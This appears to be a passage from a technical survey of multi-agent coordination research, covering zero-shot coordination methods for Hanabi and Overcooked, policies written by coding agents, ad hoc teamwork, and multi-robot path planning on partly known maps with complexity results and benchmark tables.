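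Hu and colleagues also asked 20 members of a board game club to play one game with an other-play agent and one with a strong self-play agent. They averaged 15.75 points with the other-play agent and 9.15 with the self-play agent. On the same decks, the other-play agent did better 15 times and worse three times, with two ties. This is good evidence for a small trial, but the players still lost all their lives in 45% of games with the other-play agent.

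Other-play needs a list of symmetries. A program can learn approximate ones, as Muglich, Forkel and colleagues showed for Hanabi in *Expected Return Symmetries* (2025). But relabelling cannot remove every arbitrary convention. If an agent uses a hint about any colour to mean "play your fifth card", shuffling the colours doesn't change what the hint means.

### Off-belief learning

A code like this works only if the partner infers more from a hint than its literal content. *Off-Belief Learning* (Hu, Lerer and colleagues, 2021) controls how much agents read into one another's moves. An agent learns a new policy $\pi_1$ assuming that everyone has followed a fixed policy $\pi_0$ so far and will follow $\pi_1$ from now on. If $\pi_0$ chooses actions at random, an agent who receives a hint that a card is green learns only that the card is green.

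Their example is a game in which Alice sees a cat or a dog, with equal probability, and Bob has to guess which it is. Alice can signal with a light, end the game for a reward of 1, or pay 5 to remove a barrier so that Bob sees the animal. Bob gains 10 for the team if he guesses correctly and loses 10 if he doesn't, or he can decline to guess for a reward of 0.5. Off-belief learning solves the game backwards:

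1. If Bob sees only the light, he assumes that Alice set it at random, so cat and dog remain equally likely. A guess is worth 0 on average, so he takes the 0.5.
2. If Bob sees the animal, he guesses correctly and gains 10.
3. Alice expects Bob to do this. Using the light is worth 0.5, ending the game is worth 1, and removing the barrier is worth $10-5=5$, so she removes the barrier.

Self-play agents learn to use the light and score 10 with their own partners. Half the pairs from different runs disagree about what the light means and score −10, so the cross-play average is 0. Off-belief agents score 5 with a partner from any run.

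Alice's choice to remove the barrier depends on her expecting Bob to act sensibly afterward. If she thought he would choose among his three options at random, removing the barrier would be worth about −4.8, and she would end the game for 1 instead. Agents trained only to respond to a random partner do this.

Let $Q(a\mid\tau)$ be the average reward an agent expects from action $a$ after observing the history $\tau$, given these assumptions about the past and the future. The new policy is

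$$\pi_1(a\mid\tau)=\frac{\exp(Q(a\mid\tau)/T)}{\sum_{a'}\exp(Q(a'\mid\tau)/T)},$$

where a smaller $T$ makes the agent choose the best action more reliably. At the last move, $Q$ depends only on the game and on $\pi_0$. This fixes the policy there, which in turn fixes $Q$ at the move before, and so on back to the start. Each step has only one answer, so in theory every training run ends with the same policy.

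The designers can then use $\pi_1$ as the new $\pi_0$ to train a second level, and so on. Level 2 agents assume that their partners played as level 1 agents would, so they can draw conclusions from their partners' moves. Agents from separate training runs draw the same conclusions if the designers have agreed on the first $\pi_0$, the number of levels and $T$.

The proof also requires agents to move one at a time. In the lever game, both agents move at once and there is no past to reinterpret, so off-belief learning is the same as self-play. A designer can treat simultaneous moves as sequential, with the second agent unable to see the first agent's move. But the order can change the resulting policy, so the order would also have to be common knowledge.

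### Keeping agents random during training

Forkel, Ruhdorfer and colleagues (2025), in *High Entropy Regularization Leads to Symmetry-Equivariant Policies in Dec-POMDPs*, found a much simpler method that doesn't require anyone to list the task's symmetries. Reinforcement learning programs often give agents a small bonus for acting randomly, which helps them explore. A large bonus prevents any training run from settling on an arbitrary convention. After training, each agent always takes the action it has learned to prefer. Forkel and colleagues prove that in an idealised version of this training, with a large enough bonus, every run converges to the same policy, and this policy respects all the symmetries of the task.

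The table shows progress in two-player Hanabi. The first four rows come from Hu and colleagues' work on other-play, the next two from their work on off-belief learning, and the last two from Forkel and colleagues.

| Training method | Self-play | Cross-play between runs |
|---|---|---|
| Self-play | 23.97 | 2.52 |
| Self-play with other-play | 23.93 | 15.32 |
| Self-play, also predicting which cards are playable | 24.09 | 17.65 |
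| The same with other-play | 24.06 | 22.07 |
| Off-belief learning, level 1 | 20.92 | 20.85 |
| Off-belief learning, level 4 | 24.10 | 23.76 |
| Self-play with a small randomness bonus (0.01) | 24.51 | 15.45 |
| Self-play with a large randomness bonus (0.05) | 24.49 | 24.46 |

Level 1 of off-belief learning shows how well a team can play Hanabi with almost no conventions. A score of 24.46 is close to the highest average any team could reach, since some decks make a perfect 25 impossible.

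A large bonus does not work for every task. In one version of the cat-and-dog game, removing the barrier reduces the reward by 8. Alice gets 1 if she ends the game. If she removes the barrier, she gets 2 when Bob guesses correctly and −18 when he guesses wrongly, so a 5% chance of a wrong guess cancels the advantage of removing it. The bonus keeps Bob's choices random during training, so he makes such mistakes and Alice learns to end the game. In the card game Yokai, the agents could not learn effectively with a bonus large enough to close the gap between self-play and cross-play.

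### Looking at the same thing

All these methods stop agents from forming arbitrary conventions in training, but some tasks can't be solved without picking one of several identical options. Benintendi, Ruhdorfer and colleagues isolate this problem in *Grounded Joint-Attention Other-Play for Zero-Shot Coordination* (2026), using a game where two agents have to choose the same card out of five. The agents have seven rounds to point at cards before each makes a private choice. The cards differ only in colour and position, which other-play shuffles for each agent, so an agent trained this way has no reason to prefer any card.

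People in this situation would look at a card and see whether the other person was looking at it too. Benintendi and colleagues' method, MATE, gives agents a similar ability. Each agent's neural network produces an attention map, a grid of weights that records which parts of the image the network is using. MATE adds three things to ordinary training:

- Other-play shuffles the labels, so agents can't rely on a favourite colour or position.
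- Each agent receives its partner's attention map from the previous step, translated into its own labels.
- An extra training objective rewards an agent for attending to the objects its partner will attend to next.

The objective minimises

$$\mathcal{L}=-\frac{1}{2h}\sum_{i}\sum_{t}\sum_{e}q_t^{\,j}(e)\log p_t^{\,i}(e),$$

where $h$ is the number of steps, $p_t^{\,i}(e)$ is the share of agent $i$'s attention on object $e$ at step $t$, and $q_t^{\,j}(e)$ describes where partner $j$ will look, with more weight on objects it will look at sooner.

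Guessing would succeed 20% of the time. Self-play agents always chose the same card as their own training partner but did no better than chance with a separately trained partner, and other-play agents stayed at chance with both. MATE agents succeeded in 87.2% of games in self-play and 82.3% in cross-play. Cross-play success fell to chance when Benintendi and colleagues removed any one of MATE's three parts.

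MATE also had the highest cross-play scores in two harder games. In one, two agents must collect apples that neither can pick up alone, and MATE scored 0.446 in cross-play against 0.229 for self-play. In the other, a layout of the cooking game OvercookedV2, only one agent can see the recipe, and MATE scored 132.2 against 125.3 for the large randomness bonus and 116.8 for other-play. The difference from the randomness bonus is well within that method's margin of error. The agents' fields of view overlapped for only 262 of the 400 steps, which limited how much they could learn from each other's attention.

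The agents no longer need a convention for which card to choose, but they need a reliable channel that shows each of them what the other is attending to, and both must interpret it the same way. Training also requires a program that identifies the relevant objects. Benintendi and colleagues tested MATE only between AI agents, so it is unclear whether people could understand its signals or supply their own.

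### Policies written by language models

The best current cross-play results in OvercookedV2 and Yokai come from coding agents, which are language models with tools for writing and running programs. Chirra, Nakahashi and colleagues (2026), in *Coding Agents Are Zero-Shot Coordinators*, gave each agent the rules of a game and up to two hours to write a policy, as a program, that would work well with independently written partners. The agent tested its program by pairing it with a copy of itself, then revised it. It had no access to the internet or to other runs, and each run received a differently worded prompt. The finished programs played without further help from the language model.

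The table compares cross-play scores on the six standard OvercookedV2 layouts. The earlier results come from self-play, other-play and two related methods.

| What the layout tests | Best earlier method | Best coding agent |
|---|---|---|
| Inferring the recipe from a partner, simple kitchen | 112 | 197 (Claude Opus 5) |
| Inferring the recipe from a partner, wide kitchen | 62 | 211 (GPT-6 Astra) |
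| Sharing the recipe through a costly signal, simple kitchen | 46 | 137 (GPT-6 Astra) |
| Sharing the recipe through a costly signal, ring kitchen | 6 | 150 (GPT-6 Astra) |
| Forming a convention during play, simple kitchen | 6 | 172 (Claude Fable 5.1) |
| Forming a convention during play, wide kitchen | 23 | 218 (Claude Fable 5.1) |

MATE scored 132.2 on the first layout, but its agents had to learn from images, so the scores are not directly comparable. In the nine-card version of Yokai with perfect memory, GPT-6 Astra scored 7.3 in cross-play, compared with 4.8 for other-play. Policies written by different models also worked together, and the pairing of GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1 did best.

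Older models had done badly even in very simple games. Hayler and colleagues describe one in *Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents*, where agents can coordinate on either a lever with a reward of 1.01 or one marked with a big red arrow. Gemini 3 Pro reliably chose the 1.01 lever, while Claude Opus 4.5 wrote a policy that chose the arrow in all six runs. Either rule would have worked if every agent had used it. These agents wrote their programs in a single attempt, and tests by Chirra and colleagues suggest that agents must revise their programs repeatedly to get consistently high cross-play scores.

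### Is the training method itself a convention?

In all of this work, designers agree on a training method beforehand. Treutlein and colleagues argue in *A New Formalism, Method and Open Issues for Zero-Shot Coordination* that such an agreement can bring back the arbitrary conventions it was supposed to remove. Their example is a two-round game in which two agents each choose one of two levers. The agents gain 1 when their choices match and lose 1 when they don't, and each sees the other's choice after the first round.

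Other-play agents choose at random in the first round. If they match, they can coordinate in the second round either by both repeating their choice or by both switching. Both policies average 0 in the first round and score 1 in the second round in the half of games where the agents matched, for an overall average of 0.5. Because the two policies score equally under other-play, different training runs learn different ones. When an agent that repeats is paired with one that switches, they always fail to coordinate in the second round after matching in the first, and their average score is −0.5.

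Treutlein and colleagues fix this with a tie-breaking rule. A neural network with fixed random weights assigns a number to every possible course of the game, and each designer trains several policies and keeps the one with the highest average number. They prove that this is optimal if the designers may share everything about the training method except labels. But every designer then needs the same random weights, which are as arbitrary as a rule to always choose the red lever. Treutlein and colleagues conclude that designers should share only high-level ideas, not code, parameters or random seeds. They admit that the line between an idea and a detail is vague.

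Differences in implementation details may not matter much in practice. In *Is Inter-Seed Cross-Play Enough?*, Wolski, Hoernle and colleagues (2026) trained other-play agents for Yokai with 22 versions of the program, which differed in details such as network design and learning rate. Eleven versions produced competent agents. These scored an average of 4.89 with partners from the same version and 4.85 with partners from other versions, so there was no meaningful gap. However, the study tested only one method in one game, and one team wrote all the versions.

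Agreement on the method itself matters much more. Chirra and colleagues paired Hanabi agents with bots trained on records of human games and with the Will-Hanabi bot, which follows conventions that human players wrote down.

| Agent | Between runs | With bots trained on human games | With the Will-Hanabi bot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large randomness bonus | 24.43 | 11.64 | 4.41 |
| Off-belief learning, level 4 | 23.76 | 19.70 | 5.19 |
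| Claude Fable 5.1 | 19.50 | 19.34 | 14.87 |
| Claude Fable 5.1, given the written conventions | 20.80 | 18.17 | 20.25 |
| Neural network guided by GPT-6 Astra's program | 24.14 | 21.75 | 21.97 |

Agents trained with a large randomness bonus play almost perfectly with one another but very badly with the Will-Hanabi bot. Although they have no shared history, their training method led them all to the same way of playing, which outsiders don't know.

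Designers can instead make the conventions explicit. Claude Fable 5.1 turned the written conventions into a program that scored nearly as well with the Will-Hanabi bot as the bot does with itself (21.05). The agent in the last row learned by self-play, with a penalty for departing from such a program's moves, and did best with both kinds of outside partner. This approach relies on common knowledge of the written conventions.

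The shared text can also be a general principle. Hayler and colleagues told language-model agents not to rely on any signal or division of roles that they could swap for an equivalent one. With this instruction, the agents consistently removed the barrier in the cat-and-dog game, but they were too cautious in games where they had to form a convention during play.

Coding agents come closest to what Treutlein and colleagues asked for, because they share a goal but no code or seeds. They may still have much in common because they were trained on similar text. GPT-6 Astra beat every earlier method on the six OvercookedV2 layouts even though it could not name any of them, and coding agents also did well on two new layouts. Memorised solutions are therefore unlikely to explain the results, but Chirra and colleagues could not separate the models' skill from the background knowledge they share.

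### Working out what kind of partner it is

Ad hoc teamwork drops the assumption that the agents' designers have agreed on anything in advance. In *Ad Hoc Autonomous Agent Teams*, Stone, Kaminka and colleagues (2010) pose the problem of an agent that joins unfamiliar teammates, programmed by other people, without the kind of "locker room agreement" a sports team makes before a match. The agent has to adapt to its teammates as they are, even if their designers never prepared them to work with strangers.

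In the lever game, a partner trained by self-play never chooses the 0.9 lever, so an agent that chooses it gets nothing. The best response is to pick one of the 1.0 levers at random, which earns 0.11 on average. If they play ten rounds and the partner always chooses the same lever, the agent can copy it from the second round on and earn about 9.11.

To do this, the agent needs a list of types, which are possible ways for a teammate to behave. Here there are nine, one for each 1.0 lever. The agent gives each type a starting probability and updates it by Bayes' rule after every observation, as Mangalindan and colleagues' robot does with a person's possible goals. According to *A Survey of Ad Hoc Teamwork Research* (2022), this is the dominant approach, and designers commonly give every type the same starting probability.

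The main weakness of type-based methods is their reliance on a list of possible teammate types. According to *Assisting Unknown Teammates in Unknown Tasks* (2022), the agent in early work already knew the task and how its teammates behaved, so it only had to plan. That paper's method keeps a belief over possible tasks and possible teammates. In *Making Friends in the Dark* (2023), the agent must do this without seeing the full state or its teammates' actions, but it still relies on a library of models prepared in advance. In earlier systems, such as those described in *Controlling Type Confounding in Ad Hoc Teamwork with Instance-wise Teammate Feedback Rectification* (2023), experts often wrote the types by hand.

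An agent can also learn to describe teammates by a list of numbers instead of by named types. The method in *A General Learning Framework for Open Ad Hoc Teamwork* (2022) does this and can handle new teammates, provided the agent has already met others that behave similarly.

Only the adapting agent uses its list of types, so the list does not have to be common knowledge, unlike the destination lists in path finding. But it does have to contain a type close to the true partner, and the listed types usually do not adapt. Suppose two adapting agents play the repeated lever game, and in the first round one chooses lever 3 and the other lever 7. Each concludes that its partner always chooses the same lever and copies it, so in the second round they choose 7 and 3. Each has now seen its partner do something that no type on its list would do.

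## Planning on a map that is only partly known

In the lever game, and in path finding with private destinations, the agents all know the layout. Robots in a real building often don't, because someone may have closed a door or left a pallet in an aisle since the map was last updated. The robots need a commonly known set of possible maps that includes the true one, just as an agent among strangers needs a list of types that includes its partner's.

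### Two bounds on the map

Queffelec, Sankur and Schwarzentruber (2022), in *Complexity of Planning for Connected Agents in a Partially Known Environment*, describe the possible maps with two graphs. Each graph has a vertex for every place and two kinds of edge. A movement edge means that an agent can go from one place to another, sometimes in one direction only. A communication edge means that agents at two places can talk to each other. The lower bound $G_1$ contains the edges that certainly exist, and the upper bound $G_2$ also contains the uncertain ones. The true graph $G$ lies between them and never changes:

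$$G_1 \subseteq G \subseteq G_2$$

Both bounds and the list of places are common knowledge among the agents from the start. With $u$ uncertain edges there can be $2^u$ possible maps, but the planner has to store only two graphs.

The agents learn more of the map as they move. Each agent sees every movement edge at its current place. Two agents that can talk directly learn that a communication edge connects their places, and two that can talk only through a relay learn that none does. At every step, each agent pools everything it knows with all the agents it can reach, directly or through relays.

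In an example from Queffelec and colleagues, a single agent has to get from s1 to s6 across one of two bridges. It can walk from s1 to s2 or s3 and back. One bridge leads from s2 to s4 and the other from s3 to s5, and both s4 and s5 lead to s6. Either bridge may be closed, and an agent on s1 may or may not be able to talk to one on s4, so there are eight possible maps. A policy only has to work on six of them, because in the other two both bridges are closed and s6 can't be reached.

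Suppose the agent goes to s2 first. If the bridge there is open, the agent reaches s6 in three moves. If it is closed, the other bridge must be open, and the agent goes back through s1 to s3, s5 and s6, taking five moves in total. Starting with s3 gives the same worst case. No policy can guarantee fewer than five moves, although each of the six maps has a three-move route. If the agent could not go back to s1, no policy would be safe, because the agent might choose the side with the closed bridge and get stuck.

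### Why a connected team can plan like one agent

Let $k_i$ be the set of facts that agent $i$ knows about the map, and $o_i$ what it observes at the current step. Its new knowledge is

$$k_i' = k_i \cup o_i \cup \bigcup_{j} \,(k_j \cup o_j),$$

where $j$ ranges over the agents that $i$ can reach. If the whole team is connected, this union covers everybody and is the same for every $i$. The agents start with the same knowledge, so if they stay connected they have the same knowledge after every step.

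What the team knows about the map is also common knowledge. A connected team moves only to positions where the edges it is sure of keep it connected, so every agent knows that the others are receiving the same facts. This has the same effect as the shared memory described by Halpern and Moses. Queffelec and colleagues can therefore treat the team as a single agent exploring the map.

Sharing observations can make it worthwhile for one agent to take a longer route to help another. In a second example, agent 1 starts at s1 and wants to reach s5, while agent 2 starts at s6, next to its destination s7. Agent 1 can enter s5 only from s3 or s4, and either edge may be missing. Agent 1 first moves to s2, from where it can reach both s3 and s4. Meanwhile, agent 2 moves to s4, sees whether the edge to s5 exists, and tells agent 1. Agent 1 then knows which way to go and arrives after three steps, at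 the same time as agent 2. If agent 2 had gone straight to s7, agent 1 might have tried s4, found the edge missing, and needed five steps.

This help depends on the agents being sure that they can communicate by radio between s3 and s6. If they aren't, agent 1 can't move to s3 while agent 2 is on its way back through s6. Agent 1 then needs five steps in the worst case again, so agent 2 may as well go home.

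Queffelec and colleagues prove that deciding whether a connected team has a suitable policy is PSPACE-complete. The planner can check this as follows:

1. It looks for a connected route to the goal in the upper bound, as if every uncertain edge existed.
2. It follows the route until an observation adds something new to the team's knowledge.
3. For every possible result of that observation, it repeats the check from there with the updated bounds. It skips results that leave no connected route on any remaining map.

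Each repetition settles at least one uncertain edge, so the checks nest to a depth of at most the number of uncertain edges. A route may be exponentially long, but the planner generates it one step at a time and never has to store the whole route.

When the number of steps is unlimited, keeping a team connected is PSPACE-complete whether the map is fully or partly known. With a modest limit on the number of steps, the problem is NP-complete on a fully known map and PSPACE-complete on a partly known one, even if all the agents can always talk to one another.

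### What separation costs

Planning is much harder when agents may lose contact. Queffelec and colleagues assume that a central planner computes the policies beforehand and that every agent knows all of them. During execution, an agent has only its own observations and whatever its teammates told it when they last met. The planning problem is a special case of the Dec-POMDP and is NEXPTIME-hard.

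The difference from the connected case comes from what each agent knows when it chooses. Both hardness proofs turn logical formulas into maps, as Nebel and colleagues did for private destinations. Here each variable has an agent that reaches a fork with one branch for "true" and one for "false". For a "for every" variable, either branch may be missing, which forces the variable's value. For a "there is" variable, both branches exist and the agent chooses.

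In a connected team, the agents reach their forks in order, and each knows the values of all the earlier variables. The formulas are then the same kind as those of Nebel and colleagues, and deciding whether they are true is PSPACE-complete.

In a team that can separate, an agent choosing the value of a "there is" variable knows only what couriers have told it. A courier visits the fork for one "for every" variable, sees which branches exist, and then moves within talking range of the agent that needs this information. Each "there is" variable can therefore have its own list of "for every" variables that its value may depend on. Deciding whether a formula with such lists is true is NEXPTIME-complete.

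The map must also include a test of whether the formula is true. One more agent must pass a series of forks, one for each condition in the formula, and gets stuck if it takes a dead end. Another agent can see the right way through each fork, but can pass this on only through a variable agent whose chosen value satisfies the condition. The travelling agent is therefore guaranteed to get through if and only if all the conditions are satisfied.

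To show that the problem is no harder than NEXPTIME when the limit on steps is modest, Queffelec and colleagues guess a complete table of moves for each agent, check that it never relies on information the agent lacks, and run the tables on every possible map. Other cases are less settled:

| Limit on the number of steps | Team always connected | Agents may separate |
|---|---|---|
| Modest | PSPACE-complete | NEXPTIME-complete |
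| Very large, all edges two-way | PSPACE-complete | NEXPTIME-complete |
| Very large, some edges one-way | PSPACE-complete | NEXPTIME-hard, at most 2NEXPTIME |
| None, some edges one-way | PSPACE-complete | NEXPTIME-hard, upper bound open |

A modest limit is polynomial in the size of the map, while a very large one may be exponential. An exponential limit makes the tables of moves doubly exponential, which explains the 2NEXPTIME bound. If edges are two-way, an agent can always turn back, so it can explore the whole map by itself in a number of steps proportional to the map's size. A larger limit then makes no difference. If agents may not share a place, this argument also needs the assumption that agents on neighbouring places can communicate.

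*Planning for Connected Agents in a Partially Known Environment* (Queffelec, Sankur and Schwarzentruber, 2021), an earlier version, gave NEXPTIME-completeness for all cases where agents may separate. Without a limit on edges or steps, the later paper keeps the full result only for knowledge-based policies when the limit is very large, and it shows that the problem for such policies is in NEXPTIME when there is no limit. A knowledge-based policy depends on what the agent knows about the map and whom it is in contact with, but not on how much time has passed.

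Some tasks need the clock, however. In an example from the 2022 paper, robots A and B must both reach a place G, and the last edge to G comes from either L or R. Robot A knows from the start which edge exists because it can talk to a robot already at G, but B cannot talk to that robot. If the edge from L exists, A reaches L after two moves and is then within range of B. If the edge from R exists, A goes the other way and never comes within range of B.

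So B waits for two steps. If it hears from A, it goes towards L, and if it hears nothing, it goes towards R. B knows the same edges of the map when it has to wait as when it has to leave, so no knowledge-based policy would work here. B can learn from silence only because it knows A's policy and both robots move in step with a common clock. Nebel's robots could not signal by standing still because they had no fixed turns.

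### Plans that branch and plans that change

A planner can handle an uncertain map by working out in advance what every agent will do in each case. In *Multi Agent Path Finding Under Obstacle Uncertainty*, Shofer, Shani and Stern (2023) compute a plan tree for each agent that branches wherever the agent learns whether a cell is blocked. The list of cells that might be blocked is common knowledge, but it doesn't include the probability that each one is blocked.

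If the agents share what they see, the planner first assumes that every uncertain cell is free and solves the ordinary path-finding problem. It then follows the solution to the first point where an agent stands next to an uncertain cell, adds a branch for the case where that cell is blocked, and solves the rest of that case separately. A planner can instead start by assuming that every uncertain cell is blocked and add branches for cells that turn out to be free.

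The two assumptions lead to different plans. Shofer and colleagues give an example with two agents and two doors, in which the total number of actions is:

| Plan made for | Both doors open | Both doors closed |
|---|---|---|
| Open doors | 12 | 32 |
| Closed doors | 16 | 29 |

Each extra uncertain cell can double the number of cases, so ten uncertain cells can produce 1,024 path-finding problems. With nine agents and nine uncertain cells on an open grid, neither version of the planner finished within 15 minutes.

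Shofer and colleagues also plan for agents that can't communicate during execution. Each agent's tree then branches only on its own observations. Two trees conflict if branches that could both happen put the agents on the same cell at the same time. For example, a branch where door 1 is open can't conflict with one where it is closed. The planner removes all conflicts before execution, so the agents can avoid one another without finding out what their teammates have seen.

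Agents that don't communicate often find less efficient solutions. On a 12-by-12 grid with four uncertain cells and two to four agents, sharing observations saved up to eight actions and led to a shorter solution in 38% to 50% of the possible maps. In fewer than 6% of cases, the agents without communication did slightly better, perhaps because each plan is optimal only for the best or the worst case.

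Replanning avoids the large trees. In *Online Planning for Multi Agent Path Finding in Inaccurate Maps* (Malka, Shani and Stern, 2024), agents start with a map that may contain edges that don't exist or lack edges that do. When an agent discovers a mistake, the planner changes the paths of only the agents it affects. The planner also postpones resolving conflicts in the distant future, since new discoveries may make them irrelevant. This method solved problems with over 1,000 agents in less than three minutes. The drawback is that the agents don't prepare for a blocked cell until one of them finds it.

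### Sending an agent to look

Christos Papadimitriou and Mihalis Yannakakis introduced the Canadian traveller problem in 1991. A traveller wants to cross a road network by the shortest possible route, but some roads may be blocked, and the traveller learns whether a road is blocked only on reaching one end of it. Planners usually assume that the probability of each blockage is known. Solving the problem exactly is PSPACE-complete even for one traveller.

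When several agents are travelling, one can check a road for another. In *Approximating the Value of Collaborative Team Actions for Efficient Multiagent Navigation*, Stadler, Banfi and Roy study a ground vehicle whose roads may be blocked and air vehicles that can fly over any of them. Every vehicle has its own destination, and the aim is to minimise the time until the last one arrives.

In one small test network, the ground vehicle can take a short road with a 70% chance of being blocked, a medium one that is always open, or a long one. The air vehicle is one step from its goal. When the vehicles plan separately, the team takes 104.1 time units on average. When the air vehicle checks the short road first, the team takes 82.3, close to the 80.3 it would need with a perfect map. To do this, the air vehicle travels for seven units instead of one, and the ground vehicle times its trip to reach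 the fork just as the report arrives.

To decide which roads are worth checking, the planner calculates how much the ground vehicle would gain from knowing a road's state immediately. This calculation involves only one traveller, and receiving the same report later would help no more. If the gain is too small, the planner leaves the road out of the joint plan. On the small network, this reduced planning time by 43% without making the plans worse.

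Stadler and colleagues simulated a ground vehicle and two air vehicles on an island with 90 places and 166 roads. The vehicles finished 18.1% sooner with a joint plan than with separate plans, but joint planning took about 87 minutes instead of half a minute. The researchers assume perfect communication through a central planner and leave communication delays and dead zones to future work.

Even with perfect communication, a team can do worse when it doesn't know the whole map. In *An Improved Lower Bound on the Competitive Ratio of Deterministic Online Algorithms*, Shiri and Salman study travellers who start together, talk in real time, and succeed when one of them gets through. A limited number of roads are blocked, but the travellers don't know which. Shiri and Salman construct a network in which the travellers can discover the blockages only after crossing long bridges, and must cross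 back if the way ahead is blocked. They use it to prove a higher lower bound on how much worse any deterministic method must do, in the worst case, than a team that knows the blockages in advance.

In other versions, the agents have to agree on different things. In *PACT* (2026), a team of agents starts in different places and has to reach a set of shared goals. An agent retires once it claims a goal, so the agents also have to agree on who claims which one.

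In *Scalable Solution Methods for Dec-POMDPs with Deterministic Dynamics* (2025), the agents don't report what they find but can see where their teammates are. They start with a common belief about which roads are blocked. For example, if two roads are independently blocked with probabilities 0.3 and 0.4, the agents initially assign probability 0.12 to both being blocked and 0.42 to neither being blocked. A teammate heading for a place suggests that the way there is open, and one that stops or circles near a road suggests that the road is blocked. As with destinations, these inferences are reliable only if the agent models its teammates' behavior accurately.

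### Keeping copies of one map

Larger teams often keep a shared map and update it as they explore. In *Cooperative Hybrid Multi-Agent Pathfinding Based on Shared Exploration Maps* (Liu, Shen et al., 2025), each robot sends only the changes it has detected, such as a newly blocked cell, and the others add them to their own copies. The copies don't have to be identical, and Liu and colleagues expect most robots to receive an update in time to use it.

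If obstacles never move and sensor readings are always correct, this is a safe way to combine maps. Two robots can't report contradictory facts, and the order in which their reports arrive doesn't matter. A late report is still true, so the robots' copies of the map can differ only in how much they contain.

An old report can be wrong if the environment has changed. In *PILOC* (2025), robots searching for moving targets exchange maps only when they come within range of one another. Their maps record the time since any robot last explored each area, and when two maps differ, the robots keep the shorter time.

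When two robots meet and merge their maps, they know the same things, but a third robot elsewhere doesn't, and the two may soon know different things again. Some teams therefore try to stay connected while they explore. In *Scalable Multi-Agent Maze Traversal with Local Communication* (2026), a group of robots crosses a completely unknown graph towards a goal whose position they don't know. They avoid collisions and stay connected using only local messages. Unlike the teams of Queffelec and colleagues, they start without a list of places.

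### Inferring cells that nobody has seen

All these teams plan with what somebody has observed, or with fixed probabilities for each road. But a blocked cell often has blocked neighbours, because a spill or a collapsed stack covers more than one cell. The MAGIC system in *Belief-Aware Multi-Agent Path Finding under Map Uncertainty* (Parimi, Chan and colleagues, 2026) uses this pattern to estimate whether cells are free before any robot has seen them.

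The robots know which cells are uncertain, and the true state of these cells doesn't change. Before each move, every robot observes the uncertain cells next to it without error and immediately shares the results with the whole team. The robots' observations so far form a common history, which MAGIC uses to calculate one shared belief about the remaining uncertain cells.

MAGIC gives each cell $v$ a hidden score $f_v$, where a higher score means that the cell is more likely to be free. The probability density of all the scores together is

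$$p(f) \propto \exp\Big(-\tfrac{\lambda_0}{2}\sum_v (f_v-\mu_0)^2-\tfrac{\lambda_1}{2}\sum_{(u,v)}(f_u-f_v)^2\Big).$$

The first sum keeps every score near a starting value $\mu_0$, and the second keeps neighbouring scores close together. In the main experiments, $\mu_0 = 0$ and $\lambda_0=\lambda_1=1$. When a robot sees a cell, MAGIC fixes its score at 2 if it is free and at −2 if it is blocked, then recalculates the scores of the unseen cells by passing messages between neighbouring cells. If the score of an unseen cell then has mean $\mu$ and variance $\sigma^2$, the cell is free with an estimated probability of

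$$b=\Phi\!\left(\frac{\mu}{\sqrt{1+\sigma^2}}\right),$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution.

Next, MAGIC turns these probabilities into travel costs. A move to or from an uncertain cell costs

$$c=b+(1-b)\,d,$$

where $b$ is the lower of the probabilities for the two cells and $d$ is the number of steps it would take to get from one to the other without using the direct move. An ordinary move costs 1. The robots thus avoid a doubtful cell mainly where finding it blocked would mean a long way round.

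For an unseen cell whose four neighbours all have known states, the mean score is the sum of the neighbours' scores divided by 5, and the variance is 1/5. This gives the following values for a move onto the cell from a free neighbour:

| Blocked neighbours | Probability that the cell is free | Cost if the way round takes 3 steps | Cost if the way round takes 21 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 93% | 1.1 | 2.4 |
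| 1 | 77% | 1.5 | 5.7 |
| 2 | 50% | 2.0 | 11.0 |

A standard path-finding program then uses these costs to plan for the whole team, and it replans after every new observation. Even a cell that turns out to be free can lead to a new plan, because it changes the estimates for its neighbours.

### How much the inference helps

Parimi and colleagues compared MAGIC with two other methods. The first, optimistic replanning, assumes that every unseen cell is free and replans when a robot finds a blocked one. The second, adapted from Malka and colleagues' method for uncertain edges, adds a fixed penalty for uncertain cells when it resolves conflicts. For small teams, they also calculated the best possible result with a perfect map. They measured results by the sum of the robots' arrival times.

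The tests covered open grids, mazes, rooms, warehouses and maps from games and cities, with 10, 50, 200 or 800 robots. Normally 20% of the cells were uncertain and 30% of these were blocked. With ten robots and 30% of cells uncertain, MAGIC's cost was 3.6% above the best possible, compared with 9.4% for optimistic replanning and 14.9% for the adapted method of Malka and colleagues.

MAGIC had a lower cost than the adapted method on 96.3% of instances with 10 to 200 robots. Costs are comparable only where both methods finish, and the adapted method finished just 11% of its runs with 200 robots. Optimistic replanning was a stronger competitor. The table gives MAGIC's average saving against it when both used the same path-finding program:

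| Robots | Path-finding program | Cost saved by MAGIC | Runs finished, optimistic | Runs finished, MAGIC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | CBS | 3.4% | 91.2% | 88.8% |
| 50 | LaCAM | 1.4% | 100% | 100% |
| 200 | LaCAM | 1.1% | 100% | 100% |
| 200 | PBS | 1.0% | 95% | 74% |
| 800 | LaCAM | 0.5% | 100% | 94% |
| 800 | PIBT | 0.7% | 79% | 55% |
| 800 | PIBT+ | 0.5% | 100% | 100% |

MAGIC produced an average saving with every program at every team size, but the saving was below 1% with 800 robots. Parimi and colleagues suggest that a large team sees most of the map quickly, which leaves less to infer, and that crowding leaves fewer alternative routes. MAGIC also finished fewer runs in several settings, mainly because it calculates more and replans more often, so difficult runs reached the time limit.

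Unnecessary caution leads to worse plans. When all the uncertain cells were free, optimistic replanning found the best possible paths and MAGIC's cost was 2.9% higher. MAGIC also did worse than optimistic replanning in a large warehouse where each uncertain area reached only one cell from its centre, because there were few neighbouring observations to learn from and detours around narrow aisles are long.

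The starting belief also affects the cost. Parimi and colleagues tested one belief that matched where the blocked cells tended to be and one that reversed the pattern. The cost was 3.4% lower with the matching belief. A team can therefore share a belief that makes its paths longer.

MAGIC also ran on two TurtleBots, which are small wheeled robots. One robot saw a blocked cell, which lowered the shared estimate for a nearby cell that neither robot had seen, and the other robot changed its route before reaching the nearby cell.

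### When a report goes missing

MAGIC needs a network that delivers every observation to the whole team before the next move. Otherwise the robots have no common history, and one missing report can make their estimates differ for more than one cell. Suppose v and w are neighbouring unseen cells and all their other neighbours are free. Before anyone looks, the robots estimate a 91% chance that each is free. Robot 1 then sees that w is blocked, but its message doesn't reach robot 2. Robot 1 now estimates a 77% chance that v is free, while robot 2 still estimates 91% for both cells.

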